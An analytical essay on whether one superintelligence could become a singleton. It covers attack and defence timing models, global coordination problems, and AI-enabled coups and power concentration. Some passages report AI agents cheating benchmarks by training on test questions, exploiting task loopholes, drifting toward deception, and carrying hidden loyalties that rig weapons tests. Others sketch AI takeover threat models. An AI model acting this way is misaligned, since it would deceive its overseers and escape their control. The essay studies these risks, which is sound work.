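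Someone unwilling to guess at bell curves can judge only which of the three times is longest, which comes next and which is shortest. There are six possible orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give probabilities for a person who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack:

| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
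| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends |

The attacker wins if either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. The probabilities of the four rows where this happens add up to 0.92. In the other two rows, the lag and the defence are each shorter than the attack, but together they might be longer. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds against a 7-day lag and a 5-day defence, which total 12 days, but fails against a 4-day lag and a 3-day defence, which total 7. The chance of one winner is therefore at least 0.92.

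Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will often be quicker than defences, at least in computer security when neither side has invested much. A system is safe only when the defender has found nearly all its flaws. If a system has a hundred flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the chance that they found the same one is 1%. If the defender finds and repairs ninety and the attacker finds ten, the chance that the defender has already repaired all ten is still only about a third.

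Slowing both AIs equally can change which one wins. In another of their examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the second AI lags by 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If scarce computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126. The second AI then survives because its lag has not grown along with the attack time.

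### What changes when the assumptions go

The simple model has two AIs. The leader always attacks, the other always defends, and both know which of them is ahead. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. They meet only once and cannot bargain. The three times determine the result, and chance plays no part.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first consider a leader deciding whether attacking its rival is worth the risk. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, living alongside its rival at 40 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40%. If the threat of retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the threshold rises to 70%. A leader that puts its chance at 92% would still attack, and would be deterred only if it valued a failed attack below −650. Threats are therefore much less effective against a leader that is nearly certain of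 winning than against one that is unsure.

Letting the second AI attack as well makes little difference, because the second AI wins only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. Suppose attacks take days, and an AI knows it is either six months ahead of its rival or six months behind, but thinks the two are equally likely. It would win if ahead and almost certainly lose if behind, so its chance of winning is about 50%. That is enough to justify attacking if failure has no consequences, but not if failure brings the retaliation just described.

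More rivals also make defence more attractive, because the leader has to beat every one of them. If it has a 90% chance against each of ten rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 35%. If the rivals run on the same cloud software and one flaw exposes all of them, the chance is close to 90%. Ten companies might therefore give little more protection than one if their systems share the same weaknesses.

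Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both developers. If one takes extra care over safety and its AI needs 30 more days for takeoff, those days act as extra lag. Takeoff also affects the model's other terms. Bostrom imagined two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. In the simple model this gap in ability does not matter, because any completed defence works against any attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it would matter if the stronger side were more likely to win, and that more advanced AIs would need less time to attack. Bostrom's version seems more realistic, since a defence designed by a much weaker mind is unlikely to hold for ever.

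Bargaining could prevent conflict if each side trusted the other to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the sides would have this trust, because the leader could take whatever its rival conceded and still attack later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds similar obstacles between AIs and people, who would struggle to measure an AI's strength or understand its reasoning. AIs that can read each other's code might find bargaining easier. If trade were valuable enough, the leader might also gain more from honouring a bargain than from breaking it.

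The model does not cover a war between AIs and humanity, which its creators think would look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. An AI that disabled every competing AI would still face states with armies and nuclear weapons. To become a singleton, it would also have to overpower those states or get their governments to obey it.

### Leads and automated research in late 2026

Of the three times that determine the model's result, only the lag has been even roughly measured. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists the models that have each in turn topped an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 took first place in March 2023 and held it for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024. OpenAI retook the lead in April, and Anthropic in June. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still described GPT-4's run as the record.

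The lead among AI models now changes hands within weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first on its index in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), and three weeks later it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's newest release. Open-weight models are further back. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

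These figures are rough, partly because they compare released models, while companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Scores also depend on the test setup. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on one set of puzzles when it could keep its earlier private reasoning instead of losing it after every action.

If the leading companies are three weeks apart and the defence time is three days, a rival is safe only if an attack takes more than 24 days. It would survive a six-day attack only if the lag were under three days, and no published comparison shows leads that short. If the lag were three months, the attacker would have 93 days. Close competition is therefore weak evidence that nobody could win outright. A short lag would protect the others only if attacks took a month or more, as they might if the leader had to build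 physical weapons or win political allies.

Faster research would make the same lag more dangerous. If two companies stay three weeks apart while AI speeds up progress a hundredfold, the leader is ahead by the equivalent of nearly six years of progress at the earlier pace. That is much less than the thirty years Kokotajlo had in mind, but it could be enough to shorten an attack considerably.

AI already does a good deal of this research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol worked from fairly loose instructions to do the post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction in work between major breakthroughs. It added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, though this "could come sooner than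 most institutions are prepared for".

Independent tests show fast progress and clear gaps. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, the best AI agent scored 23.2% on a post-training benchmark early in 2026, up from a best score of 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Human teams scored 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record for training a small image-recognition network quickly, but also exploited loopholes in the task. Open-ended research is harder to judge, and agents did worse at it. In a Princeton project that MINT Research describes, agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already studied but not published, and those researchers rejected the results. The tests suggest that AI can speed up well-defined parts of AI research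 but cannot yet run the whole loop that the fastest scenarios require.

Attack and defence times for a superintelligence remain guesses. Epoch AI's July newsletter reported signs that AI is finding software flaws at scale, including a jump in disclosures after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Attackers can exploit each flaw until someone repairs it. The model of attack and defence times counts defence only from the end of the second AI's takeoff, but people can use today's AIs to repair their systems long before then. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this a defence head start. If the repairs held against the first superintelligence, its rivals could survive even with a lag of many months.

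## The argument that only a singleton can solve global coordination problems

Suppose rivals could hold out against the first superintelligence, so that nobody had to live under a singleton. Some people would still want one. Bostrom argues that a singleton "of a good type" could solve certain coordination problems that might otherwise have no solution. His argument has three premises:

1. Some problems destroy a great deal of value unless something binds every powerful actor.
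2. Independent actors cannot bind one another.
3. A singleton can bind them all.

Bostrom states the second premise cautiously, writing that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the highest level. The third premise follows almost directly from his definition of a singleton. But it shows only that a singleton could solve these problems, and a world dictator might not want to. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether independent powers can make binding agreements with one another.

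Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution in directions that nobody would choose.

### An arms race in numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, each have an income of 10 a year. A new weapon costs 3 a year, and a state that has it can extort 5 a year from a neighbour without it. Each cell below lists A's result first.

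| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A builds** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 7 by building and 5 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 7 each instead of 10. They lose this money even if they never fight, which is why Bostrom counts arms races as costly in peacetime too. A world authority could end the race by imposing a fine of slightly more than 2 a year on any state that builds the weapon.

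Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes a wartime version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Commanders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If they refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. They will take the gamble unless they think losing control would be more than ten times as bad as defeat. If both sides gamble and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them loses control, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

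### The race for the stars

Bostrom takes his second case from Hanson, the economist who doubted that one AI project would get far ahead. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson modelled how colonists would spread from star to star if nobody could enforce a claim to an empty one. Each "seed" lands and builds a colony, which launches more seeds. He assumed that colonists want different things, that each colony decides for itself, and that the process runs long enough for the fastest colonists to take over the frontier.

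The main quantity in the model is the number of new colonies that each colony founds, which equals the seeds it launches divided by the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If one seed in 100 survives, a colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds founds ten colonies. A colony that leaves as soon as it can launch 100 founds only one, but does so sooner. Over many generations, the descendants of colonies that launch early end up in front. At the very edge of the wave, colonists therefore convert all their growth into speed, and each colony founds just one new colony.

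Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Bostrom uses the model a little differently. In Hanson's version, a lot of matter survives because it takes too long to exploit, but whatever supports quick growth disappears, along with any colonist's interest in staying put to build a lasting civilisation.

The model leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies, as Hanson acknowledged. It also depends on many short hops. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts it with a model in which probes travel very long distances. This takes few generations and limited resources, so selection has less time to work, although competition between settlers could still change their strategies.

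Colonists who want more than speed might also keep up better than Hanson's picture suggests. They could race as hard as anyone until no unclaimed stars remained within reach, and only then build the societies they wanted. If the instructions for doing this slowed a probe by one part in a billion, it would be only ten light years behind after ten billion light years. This strategy would preserve the colonists' values, but the race would still use up resources they would rather have kept.

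### Inequality after someone wins

Extreme inequality is an odd item on Bostrom's list, because the danger is itself a singleton or something close to one. A state, a small elite or a single person might get superintelligence first and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. Bostrom argues that a singleton formed in advance could distribute the benefits more fairly.

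The parties have the most to gain from a fair agreement before they know who is ahead. If ten companies have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, each can expect 10 on average. An agreement to share the prize equally would guarantee each of them 10, so any company that dislikes risk should sign. Once one company has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 60 on average and has little reason to accept an equal share.

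### Evolution towards beings that work and enjoy nothing

In the last case, competition changes the competitors themselves. In another paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines a population of digital minds that can copy themselves. Play, art and friendship may have helped our ancestors survive, but they might not help these minds, and the ones that reproduced fastest could be those that did nothing but repetitive work. In another scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because this is efficient, until nobody is conscious.

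A very small disadvantage is enough for this. Suppose minds that only work double in number at each round of copying, while minds that also enjoy themselves multiply by 1.98. If the two kinds start out equal in number, the second makes up a third of the population after 69 rounds and about 1% after 460, which is about 15 months at one round a day.

Bostrom says a singleton could prevent this by reshaping the population's "fitness function", meaning the features of the world that determine which beings multiply. In the example, a rule that cut the pure workers' copying by 2% would be enough, since they would then multiply by 1.96. But the rule would have to apply everywhere, because the pure workers in any country that exempted itself would outgrow everybody else.

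Hanson has accepted much of this reasoning. In a mailing list post, Hanson (2003) said that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Hanson (2008) made a weaker claim, that what our descendants will be like depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era".

### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks thinks the same process could begin much earlier, with AIs that companies and armies use. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs meet all three because developers build many different ones, base new models on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

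He expects selection to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whatever they intend. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its own AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is safe. It should therefore earn more, and other companies will copy it. On this view, building a well-behaved AI does not solve the problem, because worse-behaved AIs could drive it out of the market.

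*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this conclusion because animals became selfish by having to compete for resources to survive, whereas people select AIs for usefulness. This selection should produce servile flatterers that may reinforce people's unhealthy beliefs but have no drive to dominate anyone. But customers can only reward the usefulness they see, and Hendrycks lists *appearing* useful as a separate trait that could help an AI spread.

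Experiments suggest that a lot depends on what the market pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty AI agents. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a variation on a successful agent's.

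In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote about 309 tokens per problem, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The survivors wrote less and so did less working-out, and accuracy fell to 10%. No one had told the agents to give wrong answers, and they did not know how the market paid them. When the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy did not fall, so the variations in the agents' instructions cannot explain the collapse.

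Competition can also reward dishonesty. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents revised their own behaviour while competing in 50 scenarios. The agents drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could have worked, apparently because deceptive tactics carried over better from one task to another.

These results support Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce traits nobody wants. But in the market experiment, the same kind of competition produced accurate agents once errors were penalised. This is an argument for good rules, which whoever runs a market can often set without controlling the world. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of competing families of AIs. In the model, alignment spreads only if the families that practise it gain an advantage over those that do not, even when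 people and AIs both benefit from it. If that advantage is targeted too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment at all.

### Competing firms with nobody at fault

Setting good rules is harder when the rule-makers are competing too. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could end in human extinction. In its scenario, companies start using software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in mining, construction, electricity and robot-built goods, until they no longer need anyone outside their network. Critch calls this network the "production web". It sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that it harms them. Eventually it uses up or destroys resources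 that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times, with changes such as engineers losing their jobs before managers or banks automating instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert one person. Similarly, shutting down or fixing a single company might do little good while the pressure to produce remains.

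In the version most relevant to Bostrom's argument, governments try to keep control by demanding detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

The claim that nobody is at fault is less certain. The companies in the story pursue objectives that emerged from training and that nobody can read, so their AIs may simply be misaligned. If each AI served its owners, owners who were running out of water could tell it to spend the profits on water. Competition may force a company to produce efficiently, but its owners can still choose how to spend the profits.

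Critch's story is more convincing if alignment comes in degrees. A board that reviews every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that reviews one in a hundred. Each board might cut back on reviews to keep up, even though all of them would prefer that everyone reviewed more. The boards would be in the same position as states in an arms race, and people could lose control even if no AI turned against its owners.

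Critch recommends giving AIs strong preferences against marginalising people and finding ways to make competition less intense and more cooperative. He does not propose a singleton, and he cites research showing that industries have sometimes competed to improve safety.

### How independent powers can bind one another

States have no government above them, yet they keep many of their agreements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors check. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it.

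Agreements can hold partly because states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the two states in the table choose every year, and each holds back until the other builds, then builds every year after that. A state that cheats gets 12 instead of 10 in the first year, but 7 instead of 10 in every later year. It gains nothing overall by cheating as long as it values each year at least 40% as much as the one before.

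That assumes the other side notices within a year. If it takes longer, the cheating state gains the extra 2 every year until it is caught. A state that values each year at 90% of the one before still loses by cheating if it goes unnoticed for eight years, but gains if it goes unnoticed for nine. Inspections help by exposing cheating sooner.

States could also make commitments that do not depend on future retaliation. Each might deposit a bond with a neutral bank and lose it if it built the weapon. In the example, a bond worth slightly more than 2 a year would have the same effect as the world authority's fine. The bank would have to be honest and beyond either state's control, but it would not need an army. AIs that can read each other's code might be able to make even firmer commitments.

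None of this works well against a weapon that lets a state permanently disable its rival. The rival could not retaliate later, and losing a bond would matter little compared with ruling the world. Inspectors would have to discover the project before it was complete. Agreements can also end, as the missile treaty did in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Independent powers might avoid that by binding themselves permanently on everything important. But the result would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, as it would be if ten companies' AIs locked themselves into a joint plan for the world. So the second premise is false if "bind" covers any enforceable agreement, as the missile treaty shows. If it covers only permanent and comprehensive agreements, the premise is nearly true by definition, but then the argument supports a federation of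 equals as much as a ruling machine.

### Where agreements would be hardest

Arms races look the most manageable of Bostrom's four problems, at least when the weapons need large, conspicuous facilities. Inspectors can count missiles, and they could probably find the biggest data centres. They would have much more trouble with software, or with weapons that a small group could make in secret.

It is easy to agree early on a fair division of the gains from superintelligence, but the agreement would be hard to enforce later because the winner could ignore a contract once it was stronger than all the other parties and the courts combined. The agreement would have to bind the winner's AI before anyone won, for example by having every party inspect the AI and confirm that it would hand over their shares.

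In a race to colonise the stars, rules can be enforced only before the probes leave. Anyone can inspect a launch site while all the parties live around one sun, but an enforcement ship no faster than a probe will never catch it after launch. A singleton would have the same problem with its own colonies, which might be thousands of light years away and could change their minds. It would have to build its rules into every probe before launch. Independent powers could agree to do the same if each could check the others' probes.

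Evolution is the hardest case, because agreement may not be in everyone's interest. Two states in an arms race would both rather stop, and so would two groups of colonists who each want resources for something else. A being that wants only to expand loses nothing by racing, so nobody can offer it a reason to slow down. Whether good values can survive competition with such beings depends on how much of a disadvantage those values are. Values that only affect how a winner uses its resources may be very little disadvantage, as with the patient colonists, but refusing to lie, or protecting people who contribute nothing to the economy, could be a handicap throughout the competition.

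Independent powers could agree never to create beings of that kind. Such a ban would cover one activity and would not require a ruler in charge of everything else. But they would have to check the goals of each other's AIs, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. A singleton would need the same ability to police the AIs in its own territory.

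## The argument that a singleton is a single point of failure

A singleton that could police every AI and enforce every agreement could also impose its mistakes on everyone. Bostrom called a bad singleton a major risk in the same essay where he argued for a good one. If a singleton goes bad, the harm falls on a whole civilisation, whereas most of the harm from a bad state usually falls on one country and its neighbours.

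### No outside society to invade, shelter or inspire

Bostrom lists several ways that other states can limit the damage when one state fails. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Neighbours may invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may gradually spread into it. More successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be nobody outside it.

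*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded and drove the regime out, and many refugees had already escaped across a border. A world government that behaved the same way would have no neighbour to overthrow it and no border for refugees to cross.

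The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes the same point about the large totalitarian states of the twentieth century. Rival powers destroyed Nazi Germany by force. In the Soviet bloc, the example of freer societies stirred discontent and encouraged the reforms that brought the system down. In a later essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by leaving.

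In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan explained how rivals can weaken a totalitarian state without invading it. Such a state lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in the system. It could protect their faith by cutting them off from the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without putting itself at a military disadvantage.

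Outside societies do not always help, though. North Korea has lasted since 1948 next to a South Korea that is now far richer. The North stops most of its people from leaving, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. Other countries make a tyranny more likely to end, but that can take generations.

### Who would end up in charge

In its chapter on physical threats, the Foresight Institute book argues that any position of power creates competition for it, and that the more power a position carries, the less likely it is to attract only people with good intentions. Suppose one person in a hundred would badly abuse absolute power. A lottery among everyone would pick such a person 1% of the time. But if these people are 20 times as likely as anyone else to compete for the position, and every competitor has the same chance of winning, one of them will get it about 17% of the time.

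A good ruler might also become a bad one. An 80,000 Hours profile argues that people whose power was completely secure would lose nothing by neglecting everyone else when caring became inconvenient. The profile also allows for the more hopeful possibility that someone competent would take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race to build AI.

How much this matters depends on how the ruler is chosen, since elections and fixed terms keep out some abusers. The developers of a ruling AI would have competed to build it and would have chosen its goals, even though the AI itself would not have competed for office as a politician does.

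Even well-meaning officials would be targets for extortion. Anyone who wanted to control the world would only have to frighten or blackmail the people in charge of its government. A government can make this harder by requiring several people to agree. If a decision needs the agreement of five officials, and a blackmailer has an independent 10% chance of controlling each one, the chance of controlling all five is 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason to divide power, but a singleton could do that among its own officials, so it isn't an argument for having several independent states.

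### A world government that destroys itself

The Foresight chapter also discusses Hanson's warning that if one power ruled the world, its suicide could quickly become the suicide of civilisation. The chapter raises the question of whether a world government that had nuclear weapons and believed its existence was under threat would be more or less likely to use them than today's nuclear states.

Whether several powers would be safer than one depends on how far the damage from one power's failure would spread. Suppose any great power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying itself in a given century. A world government would then have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand centuries. Ten powers with the same risk would do far better if each could destroy only itself, because the survivors could resettle the ruins. But if any of the ten could take all the others down with it, their chance of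 lasting that long would be less than 1 in 20,000. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for failures that stay within borders, such as economic decay or a mass religious delusion, and much weaker for nuclear war. A world government might also dismantle most of its nuclear weapons, since it would have no rival state to deter, although it would still need some way to put down rebellions.

In the later *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson also warns of a non-violent danger, a competent world government with the wrong goals. He worries less about a world government with today's institutions, which he thinks would probably not last long, because governments seem to become less competent as they grow and people would resist this one as illegitimate. His example of a competent government uses futarchy, a system he has long promoted, in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict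 which policies would achieve them. If the goal were to preserve the government and keep its residents happy, it might be very good at suppressing rivals while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

### How a few people could take power with obedient AIs

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to fire a nuclear weapon at American ships. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a ruler could remove this check by replacing people with AIs that are more capable than the best human experts and never refuse.

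The machines might be openly loyal to one person. In one of the report's examples, a country buys combat robots during a crisis with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out the leader's illegal orders. A coup would not require replacing the whole army with robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

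The loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company might replace the engineers with AIs that obey no one else, then order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, eventually including AIs that design weapons for the army. When the army tested the weapons, the AIs involved could be working to make sure they passed. In the report's fictional version, the head of a US government AI project does this, and robots surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

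A small group with sole access to the most capable AI systems might be able to stage a coup even if the army did not use AI. The report estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a person. Working around the clock, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that the AI uses computation as efficiently as a human brain. A workforce of that size could design weapons and build a private force in secret, with no human employees to raise the alarm. After the coup, the new ruler could also replace human supporters with AIs.

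#### Taking power without a coup

Rose Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so it does not independently confirm the report, but it covers slower routes to the same result. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. One country might also outgrow the others. No country now produces more than a quarter of the world's output. If one started with a quarter and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would have more than 99% after about 25 years. Such a gap in growth rates has no precedent on that scale, and the profile lists this route among its more speculative ones.

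People could also lose the ability to see what was happening. In a fictional scenario in the profile, the president of the United States tries to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the country's AI computing power. A government council's AIs, which run on that company's technology, forecast economic collapse if the merger fails. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which the merging companies supply, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The merger goes through without anyone staging a coup.

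*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) also finds it probably more plausible that existing rulers would use AI to strengthen their hold than that anyone would stage a coup. But it points out that AI would make those rulers dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president who replaced soldiers with robots would still need somebody to supply models, chips and repairs. Stead and Hobbs show how few suppliers there are in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. Companies in that position could stop a would-be ruler, but they could also make their own demands.

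AI models might refuse to help someone concentrate power illegitimately. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much help models give to users who want to shift power, says Anthropic's policies already forbid such help. But it also cites a finding that eight models that generally favoured democratic leaders became more favourable to authoritarian ones when questioned in Mandarin. If refusals also depended on the user's language, they would not stop a determined conspirator. Models could also have hidden loyalties, but Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks the people trying to prevent them have structural advantages, though more work remains.

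Taking over one country also doesn't amount to ruling the world, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Other nuclear states would still exist, and some would have their own advanced AI. A coup could lead to a singleton if the country where it happened was already far enough ahead to overpower the others. Otherwise it would produce one more dictatorship in a divided world. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but outsiders could still put pressure on the regime.

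### Why a tyranny might never end

Caplan thought the most dangerous technology would be one that solved the problem of succession. AI might do this, since a government of AIs could keep pursuing a dictator's aims long after the dictator died. Popular revolt would also be harder, because machines could replace the workers who might strike and the soldiers who might change sides. Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance, lie detection and mind control might prevent every internal challenge and last for ever.

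The Foresight chapter predicts that much of this technology will arrive gradually and for ordinary reasons. Sensors are getting smaller and cheaper, and people already install many of them in their own homes. Armies automate weapons to save money and lives. After the Nuremberg trials, people came to accept that soldiers are responsible for refusing illegitimate orders. A robot that can recognise such orders would take longer to build than one that simply obeys, so governments may deploy obedient robots first.

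*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not by itself show that people would be disempowered permanently, and that one must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. The usual means are the ruler's death, revolt and foreign conquest, and there are plausible explanations of why these would fail against a singleton that had automated its army and economy. It is much less clear that AIs could keep a ruler's goals unchanged for thousands of years. They would have to pass those goals on intact whenever they designed a successor, and nobody knows how to guarantee this even once. But their failure might not free people, because it might replace a human tyrant with an AI that cared nothing for them.

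Permanent rule might also be milder than the dictatorships people know. Autocrats censor and torture partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler without that fear would have less reason to do either. AI might create so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone rich at little cost. 80,000 Hours considers these possibilities but does not find them especially convincing, since a ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism.

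A comfortable dictatorship could also be a great loss if it fixed the wrong values for ever. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people can influence the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in, and they reject the view that survival is nearly all that matters. The 80,000 Hours profile gives the example of the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. A Roman emperor with a perfectly stable world government might have maintained slavery indefinitely without ever thinking of it as a crime.

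### Whether twenty AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the model of attack and defence times, tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome, partly because it makes it more likely that some powerful AIs will share humanity's values. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing them. If a single AI takes over, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs shares power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They think people are more likely to survive with some powerful advocates than with a 90% chance of having none.

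This depends on how many advocates are enough. If 20 AIs share power and each independently has a 0.1 chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. The chance that at least five are aligned is only about 0.04, and the chance that a majority are aligned is less than one in a million. The table gives the chance of a safe outcome for different requirements.

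| Share of AIs that must be aligned | One AI | 20 AIs | 1,000 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 25% | 10% | 4% | Nearly 0 |
| More than half | 10% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

With a very large number of AIs, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%. This is very good if people need only 5% of the AIs to be aligned, but disastrous if they need 25%. In that case, they would do better to gamble on one AI.

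Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but do not give a figure. The figure probably depends on what those AIs have to do. One aligned AI might be enough to protect people if it could defend a territory against all attackers, but it would always lose in a council that decided by majority vote. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that people could keep some influence by allying with AIs that are not aligned, as small states do with large ones, though such AIs might instead combine against people.

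At the other extreme, every AI may need to be aligned, for example if any one of them could release a plague that nobody could stop. Then more AIs would be worse even if alignment usually worked. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all 20 were aligned would be only 12%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise a related danger, that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer.

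The calculation also assumes independence. If all 20 AIs come from the same training method and share its flaw, either all are aligned or none are, and the chance of having even one advocate falls to 10%. In the Rodriguez interview, Kokotajlo pictures about ten AI minds from one to five companies, which might fall between these two cases. Ten independent minds would include at least one aligned mind 65% of the time. But if five companies built them and each company's AIs succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 41%. Nobody knows how closely the alignment of different companies' AIs is linked. The companies use broadly similar methods and hire each other's researchers, so treating them as independent would be optimistic.

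### Disagreement about values

An AI also has to be aligned with somebody in particular, and people want different things. A singleton that served one group perfectly might give everybody else very little. If power stayed divided, groups with different values could each keep some resources and trade.

Suppose there are 100 scenic planets and 100 fertile ones. Conservers want to leave planets untouched, and value an untouched scenic planet at 10 and an untouched fertile one at 1. Settlers want to fill planets with people, and value a settled fertile planet at 10 and a settled scenic one at 1.

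| Arrangement | Value to conservers | Value to settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Conservers rule everything | 1,100 | 0 |
| Settlers rule everything | 0 | 1,100 |
| Each owns half of each kind | 550 | 550 |
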